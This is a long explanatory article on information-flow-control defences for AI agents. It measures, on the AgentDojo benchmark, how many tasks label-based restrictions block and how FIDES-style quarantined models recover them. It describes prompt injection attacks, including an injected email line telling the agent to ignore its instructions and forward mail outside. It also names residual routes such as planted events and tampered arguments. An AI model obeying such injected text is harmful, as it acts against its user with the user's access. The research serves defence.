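# The task-completion cost of one-way safety restrictions in AI agents, and the ways to relax them

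## Agents, untrusted data and restrictions that only tighten

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by calling software functions, known as tools, that let it read mail, search files, send messages or make payments. Some of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of it is confidential. One family of safeguards deals with both by taking actions away. For example, once the agent has read a web page or an outside email, it can no longer transfer money for the rest of the session, whatever the page or email contained. Such a limit, which can tighten during a session but never loosen, is called a one-way restriction, or in mathematical terms a monotonic one. One-way restrictions are simple to state and check, but they also stop legitimate work, because much office work consists of reading something and then acting on it. Researchers have begun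 to measure how much work users lose this way, and how much security an operator gives up by relaxing the rules.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of conventional software and AI models, and sorts their tools into two groups. Retrieval tools collect information, such as by searching or reading a file. Execution tools change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command.

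*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, describes the short program that connects a model to its tools as a loop over a list of messages. The list starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. On each pass, the program sends the model the whole list and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a text answer, which ends the loop, or a request to call a particular tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the list and starts the next pass. The model only produces text, and the program executes the calls, so the program can apply a fixed check to each requested call before running it.

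The message list contains the user's instructions alongside emails, web pages and documents that anybody may have written, and the model processes all of it as one input. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in data that the agent will read in the hope that the model follows them. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent project emails and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model complies, the loop runs the call with the user's access rights. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the attack as the latest form of an old problem, which arises wherever a system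 fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

Developers train models to resist such attacks, and the training helps, but good results against known attacks can overstate how well a model resists new ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for one model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate rose from 11 percent for the strongest existing attack to 81 percent for the strongest new one. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, from an average of 57 percent on a single attempt to 80 percent after 25, across five attack goals. The model is old and its exact figures do not transfer to current ones, but the gap between generic attacks and attacks tailored to a model is more likely to persist.

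A developer cannot forbid the model to follow any instruction it reads, because agents are supposed to pick up some instructions as they work, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Tool documentation is meant to change an agent's behaviour, and an agent summarising a software issue may rightly read a second issue that the first depends on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, therefore proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it, at the point where the system carries out the actions the model requests.

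### Labels, the lattice and the join

A check outside the model requires a record of where the data in the model's context came from. Information-flow control provides this by attaching a two-part label to every piece of data. The integrity part marks data as untrusted if an attacker could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality part records who may see the data. In the simplest version, this is either everyone (public) or only some people (secret), so there are four possible labels.

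| Label | Typical data |
|---|---|
| (trusted, public) | the user's request, the developer's instructions |
| (trusted, secret) | a record from the company's own database |
| (untrusted, public) | a web page |
| (untrusted, secret) | a private email from an outside sender |

Costa and colleagues order these labels by how much they restrict. The label (trusted, public) is at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) is at the top. Between them are (trusted, secret) and (untrusted, public), neither of which is above the other. Any two labels have a lowest label that is at or above both, called their join and written ⊔. The join is untrusted if either label is untrusted, and secret if either is secret. The four labels form a lattice, which means that every pair has a greatest lower bound as well as a join, but tracking data requires only the join.

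Suppose the agent has three things in view, namely the user's request, a record from the company database and a web page. The combined label comes out in two steps:

(trusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (trusted, secret)

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

The three items combined carry the label (untrusted, secret), though none of them carries it alone. The label is appropriate because the agent now holds both a company secret and a stranger's text, which is what an attacker needs to steal the secret.

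Real systems often use finer labels. A confidentiality label can be the set of permitted readers, and the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. An integrity label can be the set of possible writers, and the join is the union, since anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result.

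Taint tracking carries labels from inputs to everything derived from them. In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow individual variables, but a language model blends all its input, and nobody can yet say reliably which part of the input shaped which part of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore track labels conservatively. Their basic tracking program keeps one label, the context label, for the whole message list. It joins each new message's label into the context label, which it then gives to everything the model produces.

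Costa and colleagues state two rules that use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects that matter, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. It may send data through a channel, such as an email or a group chat, only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data. The second rule alone does not stop an injection, but it limits what the attacker can gain from one. If only the first rule applies, the agent can send secrets out, but only while the context is still trusted, so the disclosure presumably reflects what the user wanted.

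### The meeting request

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read their last three emails and, if one asks for a meeting, create the event. They suppose that one email proposes a meeting on Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie. With basic taint tracking, the session runs as follows.

1. The user's request enters the message list. The context label is (trusted, public), and every tool is available.
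2. The model requests the mail-reading tool for three messages. The request comes from a trusted context, so the program runs it.
3. The tool returns the emails. Anyone can write to this mailbox, and outsiders may not read it, so the emails carry the label (untrusted, secret). The program appends them and updates the context label: (trusted, public) ⊔ (untrusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).
4. The model finds the proposal and requests a calendar event for Friday at 3 pm with Alice and Charlie. This request inherits the context label. Creating an event is a consequential action and requires a trusted context. The program refuses.

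The agent loses the use of the calendar at step 3, although this shows only at step 4. No attacker is involved, the user asked for this event, and the model worked out the right call. But the check uses only a label, which would be the same if the email had come from someone planting a false appointment. If none of the emails had proposed a meeting, the agent would have finished without trouble, so the restriction gets in the way only when there is an event to create. In their test implementation, Costa and colleagues return the refusal to the model as the tool's result, which lets the agent carry on and at least tell the user about the proposal. They can also get the event created by keeping the emails out of the main model's context, but that requires additional mechanisms.

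### Why rules that only tighten are easy to reason about

The appeal of the rule that produced this refusal is that a person can work out its consequences on paper. Write c(k) for the context label after k messages and m for the label of the next message. The update is

c(k+1) = c(k) ⊔ m,

and since a join never lies below either of its parts, c(k+1) is at least as restrictive as c(k). Now let the policy be such that a more restrictive label never permits more actions. Then every action open to the agent after message k+1 was already open after message k. By induction, an action forbidden at one point stays forbidden at every later point, however long the session runs. An auditor has to check one step of the loop, not all the histories it could produce.

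Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, made the same kind of argument for conventional programs. If permission to flow is transitive, so that data allowed to go from A to B and from B to C may also go from A to C, then a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues similarly that when an agent's permitted actions are narrowed, the actions already excluded stay excluded, as long as the policy's meaning doesn't change and enforcement keeps working correctly.

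The order in which the agent reads documents also doesn't affect the context label. The join is associative and commutative, so the label after ten documents is the join of their ten labels, whichever came first. Reading a document twice doesn't change the label either. An operator who knows which sources a session touched therefore knows its label. However, it still matters whether the agent acts before or after it reads. An agent that creates an event and then opens the mailbox breaks no rule, because the context was trusted when it acted. This doesn't help with the meeting request, since the details of the event are in the mail.

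The label depends on where the data came from, not on its wording, so an email that claims to be verified and harmless gets the same label as any other email. A second language model acting as a guard would have to read that claim and might be misled by it. Injected text can at most induce the agent to read more, which can only raise the label. An attacker can therefore make a session lose tools, but cannot restore them.

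The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and no tool call can bypass the check. It covers only actions, so an injected email can still make the agent give its user a false summary. It also leaves room for indirect leaks, which Denning illustrated with a conditional statement. If a program sets b to zero only when a is zero, b reveals something about a even when the assignment never runs. Similarly, if a rule governs only where data travels, someone who sees which tools an agent calls can learn about secret data from the calls alone. Costa and colleagues prove only that their tracking stops direct flows of secret data. They argue that stopping indirect flows too would essentially mean banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything secret, so even their strict baseline gives up some security to keep the agent useful.

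### From the high-water mark to label creep

Labels that only tighten are older than the lattice theory. Denning lists ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system described in print in 1969, among the systems that never lowered a label. ADEPT-50 gave each running program the join of the classes of all the files it had opened, so a program that opened one secret file counted as secret from then on. This kind of label is called a high-water mark because it can rise but never fall.

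The low-water mark applies the idea to integrity: a program drops to the level of the least trustworthy thing it has read. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) implemented this for Linux with two levels. System programs and configuration files were high, while users' files, downloads and the network were low. A high-level program that read anything low dropped permanently to the low level and could no longer modify high-level files. Fraser acknowledged that LOMAC could not distinguish a program that still worked properly after reading low-level data from one that the data had corrupted, so it demoted both. The same applies to the calendar check in the meeting example.

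Some programs could not do their jobs under that rule. The program that fetches network settings has to change local configuration using data from a remote server. The system logger copies messages from low-level programs into a high-level file. Fraser put both on a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demoted, and added the remote-login service because administrators could not otherwise work remotely. Another trusted tool let an administrator copy a downloaded file up to the high level, presumably after inspecting it. The drawback was that if an attacker took over a trusted program running at the high level, LOMAC would not stop it from doing harm.

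LOMAC could also be nearly invisible. Fraser once reinstalled it on the workstation of a colleague, an expert user, and forgot to mention it. The colleague did not notice for eleven days, but had used the machine only lightly, so the anecdote proves little about heavy use. It fits the design, though, since Fraser had drawn the line between the levels roughly where Linux already separated the administrator from ordinary users, and most daily work stayed on one side of it. An email agent's typical task crosses between levels, because it starts with a trusted request, reads untrusted mail and ends in an action.

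*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook's Secure Systems Lab, describes the problem usually called self-revocation, in which a program loses its own rights by reading something and then fails at a point where its programmers never expected a failure. If reading a low-integrity file would take away rights that a program still needed, the lab's system stopped the program from opening the file instead of blocking the later write. The program could handle that error more gracefully, but it still could not both read the file and perform the write.

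These losses accumulate over a longer run. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) describes label creep, in which sensitive labels spread to the output of every operation that sensitive data contributes to, until the policy blocks many harmless operations. Agents are prone to it because, in the paper's model, the cautious join passes the most restrictive input label on to every output, and an agent with memory keeps the label it has acquired. This can happen quickly, since the four-point lattice has only two steps from bottom to top and a single private email from outside moves an agent up both at once. Finer labels delay the end state but do not prevent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls that state label explosion, in which every piece of data is labelled as "everything" and the labels are useless.

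Starting a new session restores the agent's tools. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this reset is secure but erases everything the agent has learned so far. Any less drastic method has to relax a label deliberately. Declassification lowers the confidentiality label of data so that it may reach more people, and endorsement raises the integrity label so that the agent may act on the data.

### AgentDojo: counting finished tasks and successful attacks

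To measure the lost work, researchers need tasks with a checkable right answer and a way to attack the agent while it works on them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with both, and CAISI used it for the attack tests described above. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace (with email, calendar and cloud drive), a travel agency, a bank and the chat service Slack. Each setting has its own tools, user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals).

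| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

For each suite, the last column is the product of the other two task columns, because the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite. For each pair, it places the attacker's text in data the agent will come across during the user's task, such as the body of an email. The user tasks range from counting the day's appointments to chains of up to 18 tool calls. The injection tasks range from sending a harmless message to leaking a security code.

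Two scores matter most for one-way restrictions. The task completion rate, which Debenedetti and colleagues call benign utility, is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves with no attack present. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. A third score, utility under attack, is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. Short programs check each result by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

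Many of the user tasks, like the meeting request, require the agent to take a detail from a document that someone else may have written and use it in a consequential action. One asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. Another asks it to invite a new colleague, Dora, to Slack, using the email address on her website. A benchmark made only of summaries and look-ups would have understated how much one-way restrictions interfere with task completion.

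Comparing figures between papers requires care. The strongest models of mid-2024 solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack, so a completion rate under a defence means little without the same model's undefended rate. The number of attacks has also grown. A year later, Costa and colleagues counted 36 injection tasks, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives more than 900 pairs. CAISI repaired bugs in the original scenarios and added attacks that run malicious code, copy out user data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails.

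AgentDojo also comes without labels, so anyone who tests a one-way restriction on it must first decide which data to distrust. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targets it, so all email bodies, for example, count as untrusted. They mention the more lenient option of trusting details that an outsider cannot easily forge, such as a sender address that the mail server has authenticated. The measured loss in task completion depends in part on this choice, because the agent can read each additional trusted field without losing any tools.

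## What a restriction that never lifts costs on the AgentDojo benchmark

Costa and colleagues labelled AgentDojo's data, then ran an ordinary agent through the tasks with the label checks off and then on. With the checks on, the agent finished about half as many tasks, and none of the benchmark's attacks broke the policy. The paper mainly presents FIDES, a more elaborate agent that hides untrusted text from its main model, and uses the ordinary agent as a baseline. The baseline never relaxes a restriction, so comparing its results with the checks off and on directly measures how much a one-way restriction reduces task completion.

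### The agent and its rules

The baseline agent ran the basic loop with a single context label on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Costa and colleagues averaged every score over five runs. They marked the attacked fields as untrusted and worked out confidentiality from the data, so the permitted readers of an email are its sender and recipients.

The policy combines the researchers' two rules. The trusted-action rule allows an action only in a trusted context, and the permitted-recipients rule allows data to be sent only to recipients permitted to read it. For the experiment, the researchers extended the permitted-recipients rule to block any message containing an untrusted link, because a link can carry data out over the web. They assigned each of 27 tools to one of three combinations of the rules.

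| What the call must satisfy | Tools |
|---|---|
| Trusted action | 21 tools, including those that send money, change a password, reserve a hotel, delete a file or invite someone to Slack |
| Either rule | 5 tools: send an email, create a calendar event, append to a file, send a direct message, post in a channel |
| Both rules | 1 tool: add participants to an existing calendar event |

They set no rule for tools such as those that read a channel's messages or list the available channels.

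The "either rule" row makes this policy less strict than the one that blocked the meeting request. An agent that has read outside mail can still create a calendar event if the invitees are already allowed to read everything in the agent's context. The Friday meeting with Alice and Charlie would go through if both had sent or received all three emails, but the program would block it if one of the emails had gone only to the user. A policy that required a trusted context for all 27 tools would presumably have lowered task completion by more than the figures below.

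### Half the tasks lost

The table gives the results for each suite. The paper does not state how many tasks each suite had, but its percentages fit the original benchmark's counts of 40, 20, 16 and 21. The bottom row weights the suites by those counts.

| Suite | Completion, checks off (%) | Completion, checks on (%) | Change in tasks finished | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on |
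|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | −15.2 | 33 | 0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | +0.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | −9.8 | 48 | 0 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | −15.4 | 60 | 0 |
| All 97 tasks | 81.9 | 40.8 | −39.8 | 152 | 0 |

The unweighted mean of the four suites falls from 84.3 to 41.9 percent, so how the suites are weighted hardly matters. The agent finished about 79 of the 97 tasks without checks and about 40 with them. The small gain in travel is probably noise, since the unchecked travel score had a spread of 5.5 points across the five runs.

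In the attacks, the planted text asked for particular tool calls, using the names of the agent's tools. Costa and colleagues write that almost all of these attacks succeed without checks, which seems too strong. Without checks, 60 attacks succeeded in Slack and 48 in banking. Those would be success rates of 57 and 33 percent if Slack and banking still had the original benchmark's 105 and 144 pairs of a user task and an attack.

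The last column shows zeros, but AgentDojo's own scoring still counted about 20 successful attacks with the checks on. The researchers went through these by hand and found three kinds of case. In one Slack attack, the benchmark counts a success as soon as the agent requests the attacker's call, even if the program then refuses it, so discounting these cases is clearly right. Other attackers got what they wanted within the policy. One planted a calendar event with no participants, which the policy allows because it leaks nothing. Another had the agent recommend a particular place in its answer to the user, which takes no tool call. No attack broke the policy, but an operator who worries about false appointments or skewed advice would count some of these attacks as successes.

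The labelling rule also made a result near zero likely, because the researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks enter through. The experiment shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often an operator would mislabel real data.

The checks also lower completion while an attack is under way, though by less.

| Suite | Completion under attack, checks off (%) | Completion under attack, checks on (%) |
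|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| Travel | 73.5 | 66.4 |
| Banking | 84.0 | 37.5 |
| Slack | 67.6 | 9.5 |
| Plain mean | 72.0 | 39.2 |

The gap between the means is 33 points under attack, compared with 42 without attacks. It narrows mostly because the attacks lower the unchecked agent's mean by about 12 points. The checked agent starts from a lower score, but in Slack it still drops from 20.0 to 9.5 percent. The program blocks the attacker's calls, but the attacker's text stays in the model's context and presumably still interferes with its work on the user's task.

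### Why travel lost nothing and Slack lost most

A task fails under these rules when the agent must read untrusted content before using a restricted tool, which happens more often in some suites than in others.

In the travel suite, the agent's context becomes untrusted early because the agent reads hotel reviews, which anybody can write. But Costa and colleagues found that many of the tasks then need only tools, such as those for sending an email or creating a calendar event, that remain available in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, and none ever does in this suite. The agent can't reserve a hotel in an untrusted context, so a request to book a hotel if its reviews are good enough fails.

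Banking is the opposite case, because nearly everything a user wants from a bank, such as paying, scheduling a transfer or changing account details, requires a trusted context. Many of the tasks also tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In two of these, scheduling a transaction and updating the user's details, reading the file removes the tool the agent needs to follow them. It is hard to call these refusals mistakes, because a file with a landlord's new account number looks the same to the bank whether the landlord or a thief wrote it.

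The checked agent scored 37.5 percent in banking (6 of 16 tasks) and got the same score under attack. This suggests that which banking tasks the agent can complete depends mostly on the policy and little on the model. The score may also overstate what the agent can do. In one task, the user asks it to pay a bill like last month's, but it has no way to learn the details, and it passes by doing nothing. An agent that has lost its payment tools can therefore pass too.

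In Slack, even the channel names count as untrusted, so an agent that lists the channels to find the right one can no longer invite, add or remove anybody. The task of inviting Dora with the email address on her website also fails, because the agent must read the website first. The agent can still send a message if everyone in the channel is allowed to read what the agent has read and the message contains no untrusted link.

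Workspace falls in between. The agent can reply to people who were already on an email, but forwarding the email to a colleague who was not on it satisfies neither rule. The agent needs a trusted context to delete, share or create a file, or to move an appointment.

### Data-independent and data-dependent tasks

Some of these refused tasks really do let a stranger's text decide what the agent does next. In others, the user's request already settles every step, and the agent only has to carry data from one place to another. Costa and colleagues define this difference formally. Let D be the set of states that the mailbox, bank account and other data might be in when the task begins. For each state d in D, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final answer, that solve the task in that state. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state,

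⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

and data-dependent if there is no such sequence.

A sequence may refer to a result whose contents are not yet known. "Read the top three emails and send them to a colleague on Slack" is therefore data-independent, because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Summarising the emails before sending them is also data-independent, although a model has to read them to write the summary. This can be a quarantined model, meaning a separate model call without tools. The meeting request is data-dependent, because the agent should create an event if someone has asked for one by email and otherwise stop.

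The researchers sorted all 97 user tasks by hand.

| Suite | Data-independent (%) | Data-independent, with a quarantined model (%) | Data-dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 47.5 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 18.7 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 19.0 | 38.1 | 42.9 |

Banking and Slack have the most data-dependent tasks and the largest percentage losses, but data-dependent tasks account for only some of the lost tasks. Workspace has only 2 of them, yet the agent finished about 15 fewer tasks there with the checks on. Even if the checks had stopped every data-dependent task, about 22 of the 40 lost tasks would still have to be data-independent (at least 13 in workspace, 6 in Slack and 3 in banking).

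In those 22 or so tasks, choosing the right actions didn't require the untrusted text. The ordinary agent failed them because it has only one context, so it can't pass an email along without reading it. The losses on data-dependent tasks are harder to avoid, because the user has asked the agent to choose its actions based on what an outsider wrote.

### A second team and newer models

The FIDES policy was used as a baseline to make another system look good, so its results should be checked by someone else. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) did so in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, although they too were comparing it with a policy of their own. They rewrote the FIDES policy for FORGE, their program for checking an agent's actions against written rules, and ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each of their five rounds contained the 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks.

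Task completion fell from 79.0 to 32.2 percent, a larger loss than in the original experiment. The rules may have been stricter. Palumbo and colleagues say the rules allowed no consequential call from an untrusted context, and they don't mention the exception for emails and calendar events. The attack success rate fell from 25.2 to 1.5 percent, or to 1.0 percent excluding attacks whose calls the program had blocked. Most of the remaining successful attacks involved the text of the agent's answer, which FORGE did not check.

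In a variant that repeats the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, the policy reduced completion from 83.7 to 33.2 percent. The program refused at least one call in 287 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent finished the task in only 10 of those 287. In the 198 runs without a refusal, it finished about three quarters of the tasks. To recover from a refusal, the agent has to finish the task without the refused tool, and most of these tasks don't seem to allow that. Trying to recover also took time. Across ordinary and attacked runs, the average run lasted 10.18 seconds with the policy and 5.93 without it.

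Agents completed far more tasks with AgentDojo's tool filter, a defence that offers no guarantee, than under the strict rules. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and picks the tools the task will need, and the agent can use only those. Palumbo and colleagues measured 72.4 percent completion and a 4.2 percent attack success rate with the filter. Moving from the filter to the strict rules therefore lowered completion by 40 percentage points and prevented roughly 3 more successful attacks per 100 attempts.

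The filter seems to offer the better tradeoff on these numbers alone, but it was tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and it can't stop an attack that uses the same tools as the task. In CAISI's tests, attacks written for a particular model succeeded far more often than stock ones. The strict rules don't depend on how an attacker words the text, so the case for them is stronger where a single successful attack would be very damaging.

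GPT-4o is also an old model, and a better one might find ways around the restrictions. Costa and colleagues repeated their test with o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. o1's plain mean fell from about 84 to 44 percent, with banking again at exactly 37.5 percent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the FIDES paper and uses the same policies, provides later figures.

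| Model | Any call allowed (%) | No policy violations allowed (%) | Share of completed tasks kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 38.4 | 53 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 35.5 | 57 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 42.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 60 |

Kolluri and colleagues obtained both columns from the same runs. They let every call go through, as if a person had approved it, and then counted the completed tasks in which no call had broken the policy. They think that assuming approval makes the usual comparison unfair. Their method could overstate the loss, because an agent that met a real refusal might have found another way to complete the task. The error is probably small, since there were only 10 recoveries in 287 runs in the FORGE experiment.

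Under the restriction, GPT-5 can still complete a somewhat larger share of its tasks than GPT-4o can, but it loses two in five. The check uses only the label, so a more capable model gains nothing by understanding an email better. It can do better only by reading less untrusted data before it acts, which many tasks don't allow.

### Labels, short tasks and outdated attacks

The labels could have made the measured loss of completed tasks too high or too low. They mark all email bodies as untrusted, even those from the user's own manager, and a company that authenticates its internal mail would lose fewer tasks. But they also mark a field as trusted if the benchmark happens to contain no attack in it. In banking, the subject line of a transaction is untrusted but the amount is trusted, although the person who sends a payment normally chooses both. An operator who labelled data by who could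 have written it would distrust some fields labelled trusted in this experiment. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger.

The shortness of the tasks more clearly makes the loss in task completion look too small. Each of the 97 AgentDojo tasks starts with a fresh context, which gives the agent all its tools back. An assistant that stays open all day would carry a restriction triggered by a morning email into everything it did afterwards. In simulations by Gregory and colleagues, the avoidable part of the loss also grew as tasks went from 4 to 20 tool calls.

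By mid-2026 the benchmark's attacks were also out of date. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because current models resisted its stock attacks without any defence. They also objected that in most of its tasks the agent reads something, acts once and stops. The fall from 152 successful attacks to none therefore applies to an older model facing attacks from its own time. Repeating the experiment on a current model with the same attacks would probably show almost no security benefit and still a large drop in completed tasks. That result would instead understate the benefit, because attackers can write new attacks.

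Kravchenko and colleagues instead built their own benchmark, Bench-Corp, which has 20 multi-step office scenarios in which restrictions accumulate and the agent has to keep working. APPA enforces labels but also offers the agent approved plans for recovering from a refusal. With APPA, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88 percent of its runs. Without the recovery plans, it completed 35.0 percent. No attack succeeded in either case. Across the three models tested, agents without enforcement completed 90.0 to 92.5 percent of their runs, but 30.0 to 39.5 percent of attacks succeeded.

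The 35.0 percent is the nearest thing to a measurement of strict enforcement on a 2026 model, and it is close to the AgentDojo results. It deserves less weight than they do because the same team designed the benchmark and the system, and chose scenarios that stress accumulated restrictions. The team also tested two versions of the FIDES policy, which completed 36 to 46 percent of the runs. But these versions let through 26 to 35 percent of the attacks because they did not cover several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, so their scores don't show how much strict enforcement reduces task completion. Nobody appears to have published a test of strict enforcement on the flagship models of late 2026.

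## Hiding untrusted data so that the restriction is not triggered

The ordinary agent in the AgentDojo experiments lost access to its tools because untrusted text entered its only context. In more than half of the tasks it failed for this reason, it didn't need the text to choose the right actions. FIDES, a more elaborate agent built by Costa and colleagues, keeps such text out of the main model's context, so the context's label doesn't change and the agent keeps its tools.

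### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the design that FIDES builds on, which splits an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the developer should expect an attacker to take it over at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

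Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends the controller an instruction to show $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model directs the whole task without receiving the text of the email or the summary.

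Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the reply is one of them before passing it on. He called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection.

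### How FIDES stores and passes hidden data

FIDES uses labels to decide what to hide. When a tool returns a result with label m, the program compares m with the context label c. If m ⊑ c, adding the result would not raise c, so the program appends it to the message list. Otherwise, the program stores the result and its label in a variable and appends only the variable's name. As a result, c never rises when a tool result arrives.

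The program can make this comparison separately for each field. If the sender's address is trusted and the body isn't, the main model receives the address and a variable name that stands for the body. Willison's controller hid everything a tool returned, whereas FIDES leaves the harmless parts visible for planning.

The main model can use a variable's name as an argument in a later tool call, and the program fills in the contents just before running the tool. For example, if the user asks the agent to send their top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the model requests the emails, receives a variable name, and then requests a Slack message to the colleague with that variable as its text. The model chooses the tool and the recipient in a trusted context, and only the text is untrusted. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text.

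If the user wants a summary instead, the main model calls a query tool with a question and a list of variables. The tool passes both to a quarantined model and stores the reply in a new variable. The new variable's label is the join of the context label and the labels of the variables used for the reply. The main model can also inspect a variable, which copies its contents into the context and raises the context label to reflect the variable's label. From then on, the agent is under the same one-way restriction as the ordinary agent.

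### Answers too narrow to carry an instruction

These tools are enough for tasks whose steps follow from the request alone. For the meeting request, though, the main model's next step depends on whether any email asks for a meeting. A yes or no is enough to decide that step, and an attacker can't put an instruction in a yes or no.

Costa and colleagues therefore add a type to each label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

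Boolean ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

A yes-or-no answer extracted from a private email from an outside sender gets the label ((untrusted, secret), Boolean), while a summary of the same email gets ((untrusted, secret), free text). The policy can then permit a consequential action when the only untrusted data in the context is a Boolean, and refuse it when the context contains untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement, since the operator agrees in advance to act on one untrusted bit.

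The label is correct only if the answer has the stated type. At each step of the quarantined model's output, constrained decoding ensures this by removing every continuation that would break the required format. A program can also check the answer afterwards. In *L3M* (2026), a program uses a quarantined reader to determine whether a bug report describes a particular kind of fault, and converts the reply to yes, no or unclear. The program treats any other reply, as well as a crash or timeout, as unclear.

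Developers can allow somewhat richer answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) accepts integers, Booleans and choices from a trusted list. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a web agent whose quarantined model may also return decimal numbers and dates.

A hijacked quarantined model can still give a false answer in the right format. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose APPA system uses similar fixed formats, point out that checking the format limits an answer's size and shape but doesn't ensure that it is true. So APPA keeps the answer untrusted unless the operator has explicitly chosen to trust it.

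### The meeting request, call by call

With typed answers, FIDES can complete the meeting request that the basic label check blocked.

1. The main model requests the three emails. They carry the label (untrusted, secret), so the program stores them in a variable. The context label remains (trusted, public).
2. The main model asks the quarantined model whether any of the emails requests a meeting, and specifies a Boolean answer. The program stores the answer in a second variable.
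3. The main model inspects the second variable and sees "true". The context now contains one untrusted, secret bit. If the answer had been "false", the agent would have stopped here.
4. The main model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. The program stores these in a third variable, which the main model doesn't inspect.
5. The main model requests a calendar event with the third variable as its argument. The program fills in Friday, 3 pm, Alice and Charlie, and creates the event.

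The fifth call still breaks the rule that actions need a fully trusted context, so it is allowed only if the operator has adopted the looser rule that permits an untrusted Boolean. The type in the context label must also describe only the untrusted part of the context. If it described the whole context, the user's free-text request and the Boolean together would be labeled untrusted free text, and the looser rule would never apply.

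A malicious email can still influence the time, title and invitees that the quarantined model extracts, though it can't make the agent call a different tool. The policy in the FIDES experiments checks whether the decision to make a call was trusted but doesn't check the labels of the arguments, so an attacker's email could presumably name an outsider as a participant and have the quarantined model copy text from the other two emails into the invitation. Requiring the participants' names to come from trusted data would prevent this, but it would also block the real meeting, because Alice's and Charlie's names come from an email.

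*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agent defences, finds the same limit in two-model agents generally. Separating the models stops an attacker from injecting tool calls, but the attacker can still inject content into a value that the plan later uses.

### How much repeated questions let through

One Boolean lets through one bit, but an agent may ask many questions. If each of n answers comes from a list of k options, there are at most kⁿ possible sequences of answers, so together they carry at most

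n × log₂ k bits.

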